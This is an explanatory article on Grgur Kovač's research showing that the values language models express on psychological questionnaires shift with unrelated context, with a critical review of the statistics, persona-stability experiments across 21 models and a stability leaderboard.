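# Grgur Kovač's critique of psychometric questionnaires for measuring the values of language models

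## What is Kovač's objection to giving a language model a values questionnaire?

Grgur Kovač is an artificial intelligence researcher who studies how far the concepts and methods of psychology apply to large language models (LLMs). These programs learn to produce text from very large collections of text, and they underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Kovač wrote his doctoral thesis with the Flowers team at Inria, the French national institute for computer science research, under Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Peter Ford Dominey. The Université de Bordeaux's notice *Phd defense on 05-11-2025* (2025) lists his defence for 5 November 2025.

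Since about 2022, researchers have given LLMs questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, and some have reported the results as the model's personality or values. Kovač objects that such a result describes the model in one setting and is weak evidence about any other. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues first made this argument in a July 2023 preprint, *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, and tested it on ChatGPT. A year later, *Stick to your role!* by Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (PLOS ONE, 2024) extended the work to 21 models. Both papers became chapters of Kovač's thesis, *Building, evaluating and understanding socio-cultural AI* (2025).

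### How a values questionnaire works

The main instrument in this work is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). It is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory that people in different cultures share the same ten basic values but rank them differently. He arranges the values in a circle, divided into four groups, with conflicting values, such as power and universalism, on opposite sides.

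| Group | Value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | independent thought and action |
| | Stimulation | excitement, novelty and challenge |
| | Hedonism | pleasure for oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | personal success by social standards |
| | Power | status, and control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
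| | Conformity | restraint of impulses that might upset others or break norms |
| | Tradition | respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | the welfare of people close to oneself |
| | Universalism | tolerance and care for all people and for nature |

Each item of the PVQ is a short portrait of a person. One begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him" and adds that he likes to do things in an original way. The respondent rates how much this person resembles them on a six-point scale from "Not like me at all" to "Very much like me". A high rating on this item raises the score for self-direction. The 2024 study used a 40-portrait version, which has male and female forms. The answers yield ten scores, which together make up the respondent's value profile.

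A model cannot tick a box, so Kovač and colleagues replaced the instruction to put an X on the form with an instruction to select an option. Each prompt contained this instruction, one portrait and six lettered answers, and ended with the word "Answer:". They recorded the letter the model rated most probable. Each portrait went into a separate prompt, without the model's earlier answers. A model's context is all the text it is given before it answers, including the instructions, any earlier conversation and the format of the question. The scores show the model's expressed values, meaning the priorities visible in its answers in that context. The term does not imply that the model holds those values.

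The 2023 study used two further instruments. The Values Survey Module (VSM), by Geert Hofstede, measures cultural values on six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Hofstede's research began with a comparison of IBM employees in 40 countries. The module has 24 questions on a five-point scale, four for each dimension, and the score for a dimension is

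s = A(q₁ − q₂) + B(q₃ − q₄) + C,

where the q's are the four answers, A and B are fixed weights and C is a constant that shifts the range. For individualism both weights are 35, and Kovač and colleagues set C to zero, so scores can run from −280 to 280. Because the formula subtracts answers from one another, a general habit of choosing high numbers cancels out. The other instrument comes from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) and covers the Big Five personality traits: neuroticism, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Here the respondent marks agreement with a series of statements.

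### The argument

Psychologists designed these questionnaires for people, and they could assume that a person's answers would not depend much on unrelated context. For example, Kovač and colleagues say that reading a random Wikipedia article should not significantly change most people's answers to questions about values. Answers from a single sitting can reveal what a person values in other settings and at later times only if this assumption holds.

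People roughly satisfy the assumption. The 2023 paper relies on a review by Lilach Sagiv and colleagues (2017), which found that personal values are fairly stable over the lifespan. But values drift as people grow up, and psychologists can change them deliberately. In one experiment, young adults gave more weight to benevolence after reading about how helpful people are and how helping others benefits oneself. Kovač and colleagues reply that a text of that kind is meant to promote a particular value, while the contexts in their own experiments are not. The reply is fair, but they compared their models with published studies of ageing, war service and deliberate persuasion, and did not put human volunteers through the same irrelevant contexts. Their argument therefore assumes, very plausibly but without a direct test, that a paragraph about jazz would have little effect on the values people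 express.

The LLMs in the 2023 experiments did not satisfy the assumption. ChatGPT's scores changed on nearly every value when the researchers changed only the topic of a preceding conversation, the genre in a paragraph about music, or the format of the question. Kovač and colleagues call this an "unexpected perspective shift", meaning a change in expressed values that follows a change of context seemingly unrelated to values.

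From this they conclude that a questionnaire result "says little about which values a model would express in other contexts". Asking more questions does not solve this. If every portrait arrives in the same bare multiple-choice format, using forty instead of four only gives a more reliable reading of the model in that format. The 2024 paper criticizes standard evaluation in general for the same reason, since it puts many different questions to a model in much the same minimal context. The paper calls for researchers to ask the same questions in many contexts as well.

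### An individual or a superposition of perspectives

In their 2023 paper, Kovač and colleagues trace the practice they criticise to a metaphor, "LLM as an individual". Researchers who adopt it treat the model as a study participant whose values and personality a test will reveal. Kovač and colleagues describe the metaphor as often implicit, and connect it with the human tendency to see a person in anything that uses language well.

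They propose "LLM as a superposition of perspectives" instead. A perspective here is the standpoint from which a context leads the model to write, together with the values, traits, knowledge and abilities that go with it. They attribute the model's ability to write from so many standpoints to its training. The training text comes from many people and communities, and developers later adjust the model using the judgements of human raters (reinforcement learning from human feedback), who also differ from one another.

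The word "superposition" comes from quantum mechanics, where a particle can be in a combination of several states until a measurement yields one of them. In the comparison, the model corresponds to the particle and the prompt to the measurement. Kovač gives the example of a Wikipedia article placed in the context, which collapses the superposition into the perspective of the article's writer. The parallel is loose, because a measurement changes the particle, whereas a prompt leaves the model's parameters untouched and the next conversation can start afresh. A superposition in physics is also a definite state, which determines how often each result will turn up over many measurements on identically prepared particles, and therefore their average. So the comparison doesn't suggest that there are no general facts about the model to find.

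The 2023 paper also makes the stronger claim that it is impossible to use an LLM without inducing some perspective. Even the choice of language has an effect, as Arnav Arora and colleagues found when they gave models translated versions of a questionnaire and obtained different cultural values. If the claim is right, even a question with no persona (a character the model is told to simulate) and no preceding conversation is not a neutral test of the model. It is one context among others, and probably not a typical one, since few people talk to chatbots through multiple-choice questions.

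Two earlier accounts are similar to this one. In 2022 Jacob Andreas proposed that researchers regard an LLM as a model of the agents connected with a text, such as its likely writer, rather than as an agent itself. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described LLM behaviour as role-play in which the context determines the character. Kovač and colleagues consider their account broader than Shanahan's because a perspective need not be a character. For example, a model can continue a log file generated by an automatic process, or a large program that thousands of people may have written, from the perspective the text implies. These examples also distinguish their account from Andreas's if an agent must have beliefs and aims.

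The broader term fits their data well. In one experiment the same question appeared as a chat message, as program code and as a configuration file, and these formats don't clearly correspond to different characters. But if every context brings a perspective with it, then any change in the scores counts as a change of perspective, and only experiments, not the metaphor, can show which contexts will change which values.

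### Two readings of the objection

In short, Kovač objects that the question "what are this model's values?" is ill-posed. This could mean two things, which need different evidence. The weaker reading is that a model's scores in one context do not predict its scores in another, an empirical claim that may be true of some models and false of others. The stronger reading is that an LLM has no context-free value profile, so a researcher who looks for one has misunderstood what kind of thing an LLM is.

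Most of the papers' wording supports the weaker reading. The 2023 paper concludes that values from a single context "seem to say little" about another. The 2024 paper warns that results from minimal contexts "may be little informative about the model's behavior in deployment", and finds that the human assumption fails for "many LLMs", which leaves room for exceptions. The preprint version, *Stick to your Role!* by Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), supports this reading more strongly. It treats context-dependence as a property that models have to different degrees, like size or knowledge, and reports that some model families are steadier than others. A perfectly steady model would in effect have a context-free profile, so it would be hard to rank models by steadiness while ruling out such a profile from the start.

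The stronger reading also has support, mainly where Kovač and his coauthors explain their metaphor. They reject the individual metaphor outright for LLMs in general, not only for the models they tested, and they claim that every use of a model induces a perspective. Kovač states the stronger view most clearly in his thesis, where he writes that "rather than exhibiting a persona, a culture, or a set of values", LLMs behave in a way that always depends on the context. Elsewhere in the thesis, however, he warns against *naive* use of questionnaires and describes the task as adapting psychological methods to AI. The experiments support the weaker reading, and the stronger one is his interpretation of the results.

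The weaker reading does not imply the stronger, because an LLM could have a stable average profile even if every single-context test of it were misleading. Suppose a model scores 2 on benevolence in half of all contexts and 6 in the other half, with no pattern that a tester could spot. The tester could not use one score to predict the next, but would get an average of about 4 over many contexts, and so would a second tester with a fresh sample of contexts. Similarly, a city has a climate even though one day's temperature is a poor guide to the temperature six months later.

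Such an average may not match the model's score in any context. The model in the example, for instance, never scores 4. The average also depends on which contexts are sampled. It equals Σ p(c)s(c), where s(c) is the model's score in context c and p(c) is that context's share of the sample, and nothing inside the model determines those shares. A company could take the shares from its own traffic and get a good profile of the model as its customers use it. Another company, whose customers mostly write code, might get a different profile of the same model. The stronger reading is therefore partly right, because a profile describes a model over a particular range of contexts.

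In principle the same holds for people, since they always fill in a questionnaire in some situation. A human profile is useful because a person's scores vary little across ordinary situations, so almost any sensible choice of situations gives nearly the same average. The fact that every prompt carries a perspective therefore can't establish the stronger reading without evidence that the scores vary widely. How widely they vary has to be checked for each model.

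### What follows for psychological studies of LLMs and for alignment tests

In their 2023 paper, Kovač and colleagues question the interpretation of several studies. Marilù Miotto and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a personality inventory and a values scale. Xingxuan Li and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 and another model, FLAN-T5, a Big Five inventory and a test for "dark" traits such as psychopathy. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 a series of tests from cognitive psychology, and later tested a specially trained LLaMA model on decision-making tasks. Kovač and colleagues conclude that such studies cannot support general statements about a model without evidence of how the results vary with context. They say the same of ordinary benchmarks that test knowledge and ability in a single format.

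Kovač and colleagues did not repeat those studies in new contexts, and their experiments on irrelevant context used other models, mainly a March 2023 version of ChatGPT. Their work therefore does not refute any particular earlier result. This suggests that the earlier studies still show that GPT-3 obtained a certain score on a certain scale under a certain prompt, but that more evidence is needed to claim that GPT-3 has a particular personality. Some of the earlier researchers had also noticed the problem. In their 2024 preprint, Kovač and colleagues list Binz and Schulz among those who found that changing the prompt affected the results, and cite Li and colleagues for both sensitivity and robustness.

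The objection is least secure when extended to abilities. The 2023 experiments measured values and personality traits, and the 2024 preprint leaves cognitive abilities and knowledge to future work. Solving a hard problem in one context is also evidence that a model can solve it, even if it fails in others, whereas one benevolent answer is weak evidence that it generally prioritizes benevolence. The objection should therefore count more against reports of failure than reports of success, and most against reports of values.

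Kovač and colleagues themselves draw one consequence for value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values their developers or users intend. They write that standard benchmarks, including psychological questionnaires, "by themselves, cannot estimate a model's behavior in deployment", because users will expose the model to contexts that no tester foresaw. We can infer from this that a good score on a multiple-choice test of values in one format supports a claim about that format only. We can also infer that a developer worried about rare but serious misbehaviour needs to know about the worst contexts, which a reassuring average over many contexts can hide.

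Context-dependence is not always a fault. In the 2024 preprint, Kovač and his co-authors point out that an assistant may be safer if its values stay the same even when a user asks it to play someone else, while a social scientist simulating a population needs the values to change with each persona.

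## What happened to the scores when only the context changed?

The main evidence for the objection comes from experiments that Kovač and colleagues ran in 2023 on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released that March. OpenAI has replaced the model many times since, so the results do not describe any current chatbot.

### How the experiments worked

Kovač and colleagues gave the model each question separately. Because the order of the options can affect a language model's choice, they repeated the whole questionnaire 50 times in every context, shuffling the options at random each time. The model's score for each value in a context is the average of the 50 results, and their spread shows how much the order of the options alone can change that score.

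Kovač and his colleagues varied the context in three ways. In the first experiment, ChatGPT held a short conversation with GPT-4, which was told to simulate a human using a chatbot. A fixed opening message set one of five topics: a game of chess, a history question, writing a poem, correcting grammar or telling a joke. The two models then exchanged five more messages. The chess conversation consisted only of six opening moves. ChatGPT then received a portrait from the questionnaire as the human's next message.

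The second experiment varied the format of the question instead of adding an unrelated conversation. The same question appeared as a chat message, a configuration file, a document in LaTeX (a typesetting language), a Python program or a C++ program. The Python version stored the question and the possible answers, then broke off in the middle of the line that selects an answer, so the model had to supply the letter. In the third experiment, the question followed the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a music genre, which was classical, heavy metal, hip-hop, jazz, reggae or gospel.

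### Which values moved

For each value, the researchers ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether average scores differ between contexts by more than expected from the spread within each context. To account for the number of tests, they divided the usual 5% significance threshold by ten for the personal values and by six for the cultural values.

Chat topic and text format each changed the scores for all ten personal values and all six cultural values. The music paragraphs changed the scores for every personal value except power, and every cultural value except power distance and masculinity. The effects on the Big Five personality traits were weaker.

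Kovač and colleagues describe these shifts as hard to predict, and some of them are. For example, the score for conformity was the lowest of the five conversations after the six chess moves. Other shifts are less surprising. The gospel paragraph produced the highest score for tradition, which covers religious customs. The poem conversation, about dawn, birds, flowers and rivers, produced the highest score for universalism, which includes care for nature. In another experiment, the researchers told the model it was an AI expert in a music genre. The gospel and classical experts scored higher on tradition, and the hip-hop expert scored higher on power and achievement. In his thesis, Kovač adds that this result points to underlying biases in LLMs.

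Some of the contexts were related to values, so a careful tester could have foreseen part of the effect. This does little to justify relying on a single questionnaire, though, because ordinary conversations also mention religion and nature.

### The comparison with people

A statistically significant shift can still be small, so Kovač and colleagues used five published studies to compare the shifts with changes in people's values.

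Three of these followed people over time. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence*, repeatedly gave the PVQ to 382 pupils over two years, starting when they were 10. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, tested 270 young adults three times over eight years. Ralph Sundberg tested Swedish soldiers before and after six months in Afghanistan.

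In the other two studies, psychologists tried to change values on purpose. Anna Döring and Alessa Hillbrink showed teenagers a 33-minute film of adventure and nature scenes. Sharon Arieli and colleagues ran the reading experiment on benevolence mentioned earlier.

The comparison uses three measures. Mean-level change is the change in a group's average score, expressed as Cohen's d:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s,

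where M₁ and M₂ are the two averages and s is the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their averages. Rank-order stability is the correlation between two rankings of the same people on one value, taken at different times. Ipsative stability is the correlation between two rankings of the ten values within one person. A correlation of 1 means that the order survived perfectly, and 0 means that the first order says nothing about the second.

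| Measure | Human studies | Chat topics | Text formats | Music paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest mean shift (d, ignoring sign) | 0.53 | 4.33 | 5.86 | 2.89 |
| Rank-order correlation | 0.57 to 0.82 | 0.36 and 0.42 | 0.37 and 0.54 | 0.48 and 0.54 |
| Lowest average ipsative correlation | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.77 |

The largest shift was in the score for power, which rose by 5.86 when the question moved from a chat message to C++ code. The shift of 4.33 for chat topics is less certain, because the paper gives identical figures for universalism and self-direction in five of the ten topic comparisons, probably through a copying error. The comparison between chess and the joke is unaffected and still shows a shift of 3.59 in universalism.

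Kovač and colleagues conclude, roughly, that a different file format changed ChatGPT's values more than eight years of early adulthood changed people's. They stress that the people had been through far more drastic changes. The conclusion seems right at first glance, but the three measures do not support it equally well.

### Answer orders in place of participants

Calculating Cohen's d requires a group of scores, but ChatGPT is a single model, so Kovač and colleagues treated the 50 answer orders as 50 participants. They call the analogy "not perfect" but sound, because using many answer orders, like using many participants, is meant to make a result robust.

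In a human study, the standard deviation reflects real differences between people, some of whom care much more about power or tradition than others. When it is calculated over answer orders, it reflects only how much shuffling the options changes one model's scores, so it is more like the spread from giving one person the same form 50 times.

This matters because d is the change in the average divided by the standard deviation. Suppose that an average benevolence score falls from 4.8 to 4.2 on the six-point scale. If the standard deviation is 0.15, as it might be for a model whose answers depend little on the order of the options, d is 0.6 / 0.15 = 4. If the standard deviation is 0.9, as it might be in a varied group of people, d is 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67, a sixth as large. The figures of 5.86 and 0.53 therefore do not show that ChatGPT's scores moved eleven times as far as people's. A comparison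 in scale points would have been easier to interpret.

The same problem affects the paper's comparison of six models, which measured how much their PVQ scores changed across the five text formats:

| Model | Mean shift (average d, ignoring sign) | Rank-order correlation | Ipsative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 1.40 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
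| Upstage LLaMA-2 70B | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Upstage LLaMA 65B | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| OpenAssistant | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

OpenAssistant has the smallest mean shift, and the March version of GPT-3.5 has the largest. Yet both preserved the order of their values about equally well, with ipsative correlations of 0.37 and 0.40. Much of the difference in d may come from its divisor, the standard deviation of scores over answer orders. In another of the paper's experiments, where prompts told the models which values to favour, this standard deviation was nearly three times as large for OpenAssistant's PVQ scores as for GPT-3.5's. If the same was true here, the same change in score would give OpenAssistant a d only about a third as large. A model could then appear stable on this measure because its answers vary more when the options are shuffled.

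The rank-order figures are harder still to interpret. Kovač and colleagues calculated them in two ways. First, they ranked the 50 answer orders by score in one context and checked whether the ranking held in another, which gave correlations of 0.36 to 0.54. But an answer order has no traits of its own that could persist across contexts. If the order of the options barely affected a model's answers, the 50 scores would be nearly identical and their ranking mostly noise. The correlation would then be close to zero even if the model's values never changed.

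They also ranked the contexts under one answer order and checked whether the ranking held under another, finding correlations of 0.42 to 0.54. A high correlation would mean that contexts shift the scores consistently, which is hardly evidence of stable values. Both sets of figures are below the human range, but neither measures what the human figures measure. In their 2024 study, Kovač and colleagues ranked simulated characters instead, which is much closer to ranking people.

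That later study also describes such comparisons as skewed in the models' favour, because years of growing up should change people's values more than a change of topic changes a model's. This is true of the circumstances compared, but a small spread over answer orders inflates the models' Cohen's d, which biases the comparison against them. How far the two biases cancel out is unknown.

### The order of values within one profile

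The ipsative result avoids most of this problem. For each answer order, Kovač and colleagues correlated the ten scores from one context with the ten scores from another, then averaged the 50 correlations. This calculation does not divide by the spread between answer orders. It is also close to the one used for humans, which correlates each person's ten scores at two times and averages over people.

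Noise from the shuffled options could still lower the correlations. But the music experiment used the same procedure, and its 15 pairs of paragraphs all had correlations between 0.77 and 0.92, so noise of that size cannot explain a fall to 0.05.

The music result also counts against the broadest version of Kovač's claim. The paragraphs changed the level of nearly every value, but the order of priorities stayed largely intact, at least as stable as the soldiers' priorities over six months of war (0.75). Across all three experiments, 24 of the 35 pairs of contexts had correlations above the human low of 0.59. Of the 11 pairs below it, seven involve Python or C++ code and the other four involve the joke conversation. In this model, a few contexts produced the large changes in priorities, and most of the others had comparatively little effect.

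The human low of 0.59 is an average, and individuals vary widely around it. In the study of young adults by Vecchione and colleagues, a quarter of the respondents had correlations of 0.45 or less over the first four years, and one of Sundberg's soldiers had a correlation of −0.47. So some people reorder their values as thoroughly as ChatGPT did in these contexts, but they did so over years or during a war.

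### Is a question in C++ a fair test?

The five human studies gave people the same questionnaire twice, with a film, a text or a period of their lives in between, whereas the format experiment changed the questionnaire itself from chat to C++. A closer human comparison would be to give programmers the PVQ once on paper and once as source code. They would probably recognise the same question and answer in much the same way, but none of the five studies tested this.

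It is also unclear whether the model was still describing itself. Someone who completes an unfinished program is usually choosing a plausible value for a variable, even if text inside the program asks what "you" are like. Kovač and colleagues could reply that this is their point, since code brings a different perspective. But if the prompt no longer works as a request for self-description, the result shows only that the questionnaire fails in that format, not that the model expresses different values there.

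The results give some reason to suspect such a failure. The median correlation is 0.00 both between chat and C++ and between C++ and the configuration file. This would happen if, under many answer orders, the model gave every portrait in C++ the same rating. Identical ratings leave no ranking to correlate, and researchers often record the correlation in such cases as zero. The shifts in scores are also consistent with this explanation, since benevolence, universalism and self-direction, on which a helpful chatbot would be expected to score high, were lower in C++ than in chat, while power was higher. The published averages are not enough to show whether this happened. Kovač and colleagues were aware of the general danger. They left the least controllable models out of their six-model comparison because a model can look stable by giving every question the same response.

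The conversations make a fairer test, since people often chat before they fill in a form. The joke disrupted the scores most, with a correlation of 0.40 between the joke and grammar conversations. But in the transcript printed in the paper, GPT-4, which was supposed to be playing the human, slipped out of its role after the joke and wrote, "As an AI chatbot, I don't have personal needs or tasks". Soon afterwards ChatGPT answered questions about how much it resembled people who want success, pleasure or security. GPT-4's remark may have changed the answers more than the joke did. Separating the two effects would take several joke conversations, some with such a remark and some without, but the paper prints only one conversation for each topic.

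## What would Kovač measure instead, and what has that shown?

Kovač and colleagues want researchers to routinely measure a model in many contexts and report how much its answers vary, since one context may be a poor guide to the next. They treat this variation as a property of the model, like its size, and measure it by repeating the same questionnaire after different conversations.

### Wanted and unwanted change

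A model told to play Gandalf should express different values from one told to play Sauron, the villain of the same books. Kovač and colleagues call this change wanted because the instruction asks for it. A change is unwanted if it comes from something that should not affect values, such as a conversation being about chess instead of grammar.

The amount of wanted change that is useful depends on the application. A sociologist simulating a population needs more of it than a developer building an assistant. In their 2023 paper, Kovač and colleagues interpret ROOTS, a collection of training text in 47 natural languages, as an attempt to make a model's cultural perspective more adjustable. They see Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles, as an attempt to make that perspective less adjustable.

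The sociologist and the assistant's developer would both prefer that chess had no effect on the values a model expresses. A single figure for context-dependence would therefore be of little use to either, so the researchers measure the two kinds of change separately.

### Perspective controllability

Perspective controllability is the measure of wanted change. It captures how far a deliberate instruction moves a model's scores towards the values it names. Kovač and colleagues gave each model an instruction such as "You are a person attributing extremely more importance to high individualism", followed by the questionnaire. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and calculated

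C = (mean score on the targeted values) − (mean score on all other values).

Suppose the instruction asks for self-enhancement, which consists of power and achievement. If the model scores 0.9 on power and 0.8 on achievement, the targeted mean is 0.85. If the other eight values average 0.35, then C = 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50. The researchers calculated C for each target (for the PVQ, the four groups of values) and averaged the results. A model that ignored its instructions would give the same profile every time. The values it scored highest on would raise C when they were the target and lower it when they were not, so the average C would be close to zero.

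The researchers worded the instruction in the second or the third person, and put it either in the user's message or in the system message, a separate slot for a developer's instructions. These are the best results for some of the models:

| Model | PVQ | VSM (cultural values) | IPIP (personality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
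| Zephyr 7B | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Upstage LLaMA 65B | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Upstage LLaMA-2 70B | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| OpenAssistant | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The paper reports 16 models, although its results table lists 17. All the models not in the table above scored below 0.16 on every questionnaire, and the instructions had almost no effect on three older OpenAI models, Ada, Babbage and Curie. Training a model to follow instructions seems to matter a great deal, since plain LLaMA 65B scored only 0.09 on the PVQ, while a version trained this way by the company Upstage scored 0.52.

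A model's controllability also depends on context. The March version of GPT-3.5 scored 0.68 for controllability on the PVQ when the system message addressed it in the second person and 0.56 when the message used the third person. No wording was best for every model and questionnaire, so a low score may only reflect a poor choice of wording.

A higher score is not always more realistic, either. To score 1, a model would have to give the targeted values the highest rating and everything else the lowest, which would produce a caricature of a person. The instructions also name the values, so the test partly measures whether a model can match the word "power" to a portrait of someone who wants power. An experiment in the appendix to Kovač's thesis avoids this by naming a fictional character and leaving the values implicit. The March version of GPT-3.5 still expressed different values for different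 characters, broadly as expected.

### Rank-order and ipsative stability

Controllability does not show whether a persona survives a change of topic. For this the researchers returned to rank-order and ipsative stability. As Kovač and colleagues explain in the conference version of the 2024 study, both are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings of the same things:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

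where n is the number of things ranked and d is the difference between the two ranks of each one.

Rank-order stability compares several personas on one value. Suppose that after a chat about grammar, Galadriel scores highest on benevolence, Boromir second and Sauron third. After a joke, Boromir comes first, Galadriel second and Sauron third. The ranks 1, 2, 3 have become 2, 1, 3, so the squared differences add up to 2 and r = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The researchers average r over all pairs of contexts and all ten values.

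Ipsative stability measures how similar one persona's ranking of several values remains across conversations. If Galadriel ranks universalism first, benevolence second, security third and power fourth after the grammar chat, and only benevolence and security swap places after the joke, the correlation between the two rankings is r = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it gave every character Galadriel's profile in every context, each character's order of values would be perfectly stable, but the characters would have no differences to rank.

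### Twenty-one models and 110 personas

The 2024 study applied both measures to 21 models from six families. Kovač and colleagues had each model play 60 characters from J. R. R. Tolkien's books, including several villains, and 50 well-known real people, from Nelson Mandela to Joseph Stalin. A second copy of the model played a human user and opened a conversation on one of the five topics from the 2023 experiment. After three more messages, the model answered the 40 portraits as its persona, each in a separate copy of the conversation. With five repetitions, each model answered 60,000 questions as the Tolkien characters and 50,000 as the real people.

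The most stable model was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from Mistral AI. Its rank-order stability was 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real people. No model reached the human figures from the studies by Vecchione and colleagues, which were 0.57 for the children and 0.66 for the young adults.

This result is stronger than the 2023 rank-order figures, which ranked answer orders rather than personas. Gandalf and Sauron have different values, so a model that simulates them well should keep those values distinct whatever the topic. The task should also be easier than the human one, because the characters are well established.

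The results were quite different without a persona. Mixtral-Instruct had an ipsative stability of 0.84, and Alibaba's Qwen-72B reached 0.73. With ten values, a score of 0.84 is roughly equivalent to swapping two values three or four places apart in the ranking and leaving the rest unchanged. Other models were much less stable, such as LLaMA-2 70B at 0.17.

The figure for Mixtral-Instruct counts against a sweeping form of Kovač's objection. A tester who gave this model the PVQ after a conversation about grammar could have predicted fairly well how it would rank its values after a joke or a game of chess, though the same test would have revealed very little about LLaMA-2 70B. So whether a single questionnaire is informative depends on the model, at least for short conversations on these five topics.

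Mixtral-Instruct's 0.84 is above the human figures of 0.59 and 0.66, but Kovač and colleagues do not conclude that the model is as stable as a person, because staying stable through a change of topic is much easier than staying stable through years of growing up.

The researchers call stability a property of the model mainly because the same families repeatedly scored higher. Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 were generally more stable than LLaMA-2 and Phi, with and without personas. The scores themselves are less certain than the ranking. When the researchers used 14 contexts instead of five, Mixtral-Instruct still beat Mistral-7B-Instruct, but its average stability for the Tolkien characters was 0.33, and stability tended to be lower with longer opening messages. A stability score, like an average value profile, describes a model over a particular range of contexts.

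The study also suggests that a model that works well as an assistant may not be good at playing characters. Every model with instruction or chat training had higher ipsative stability than its untuned version, but the effect on rank-order stability was mixed. Kovač and colleagues suspect that training a model to avoid unwanted behaviour makes it worse at playing villains. They did not test this directly, and the models differed in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it.

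### What happens in longer conversations

The researchers also ran longer conversations with Mixtral-Instruct and the Tolkien characters. Rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43 (the text gives both 0.15 and 0.162), and most of the decline had happened by the 35th message. Ipsative stability stayed high throughout.

A likely explanation is that the characters were becoming more alike. To check, Kovač and colleagues gave the model the questionnaire with no persona and no conversation, and took the average order of values as its neutral profile. As the conversations grew longer, the characters' profiles moved closer to the neutral one, meaning that the model was gradually dropping its roles.

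In one of the paper's sample conversations, this starts early. The model is playing Gandalf and correcting a sentence. When the simulated user compliments it, it replies that "kind words from Gandalf are always appreciated" and offers to help with any questions. It has apparently mistaken the user for Gandalf and gone back to being an assistant. Part of the decline may therefore come from the second copy of the model, which was a poor substitute for a human user.

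The finding matters most to people who simulate populations. Kovač and colleagues warn that a model may express many cultures in a brief test and then converge on one overrepresented culture or set of values in longer use. A sociologist who checked the personas only at the start would miss this change. But the experiment covered only one model and one set of characters, and other models may stay in character for longer.

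### Do the scores match what a persona chooses?

Kovač and colleagues also gave the personas three tasks that call for a choice. In the donation task, a Tolkien character has ten silver coins and decides how many to give a beggar, who may be an elf, a dwarf, an orc, a human or a hobbit. In the stealing task, the character finds a bag of gold with the owner's name on it, and can keep it, hand it to the bartender or take it to the owner. In the religion task, a persona based on a real person decides how much time to set aside for activities such as prayer and reading holy texts. The researchers then measured whether the personas ranked in the same order from one conversation topic to another.

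| Task | Personas | Most stable model | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ | Tolkien characters | Mixtral-Instruct | 0.43 |
| PVQ | Real people | Mixtral-Instruct | 0.50 |
| Religion | Real people | Qwen-72B | 0.68 |
| Donation | Tolkien characters | Mixtral-Instruct | 0.31 |
| Stealing | Tolkien characters | GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0.16 |

The researchers describe religion as the easiest task and stealing as too hard for these models. The choice of personas probably explains some of the difference. The real people include two popes and the Dalai Lama, who are well known for their devotion to religion, and an ordering is easier to preserve when the people in it differ widely. The stealing options are also hard to tell apart, since three of them differ only in how far the character would travel to return the bag.

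In the donation task, the researchers also compared each persona's questionnaire scores with its choices. For the more stable models, personas that scored higher on benevolence and universalism gave more coins, and those that scored higher on power and achievement gave fewer, as expected. But the correlations were weak. Even the correlation between benevolence and donations in Mixtral-Instruct was below 0.3, which means that one ranking accounted for less than 9% of the variation in the other.

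Still, the weak correlations do not prove that the questionnaire and the choices measure different things. Two noisy measures cannot correlate strongly even if they have the same cause. If we treat the stability figures as a rough guide to noise, the highest correlation to expect for Mixtral-Instruct is about √(0.43 × 0.31) = 0.37, so a result just under 0.3 would be fairly close to the maximum. This estimate is crude, partly because the researchers compared scores and donations after conversations on the same topic, which could raise the correlation. Either way, a persona's benevolence score was a poor guide to how much it would give.

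The choices were also hypothetical, and the model made them by picking a lettered option. They test more than how the model describes itself, but this still isn't the same as observing what a model does during a real task.

### What the leaderboard adds

Newer models do much better. The Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, a public ranking by Kovač and five colleagues, lists 31 models and a dummy baseline. It reports rank-order stability and several measures of validity, meaning how well the questionnaire measures what it is meant to. The CFI column gives one of these validity measures, which the next part explains.

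| Model | Rank-order stability | CFI |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.810 | 0.707 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.809 | 0.693 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 0.799 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.679 | 0.719 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.660 | 0.693 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.554 | 0.620 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.281 | 0.467 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.018 | 0.457 |
| Dummy baseline | −0.009 | 0.376 |

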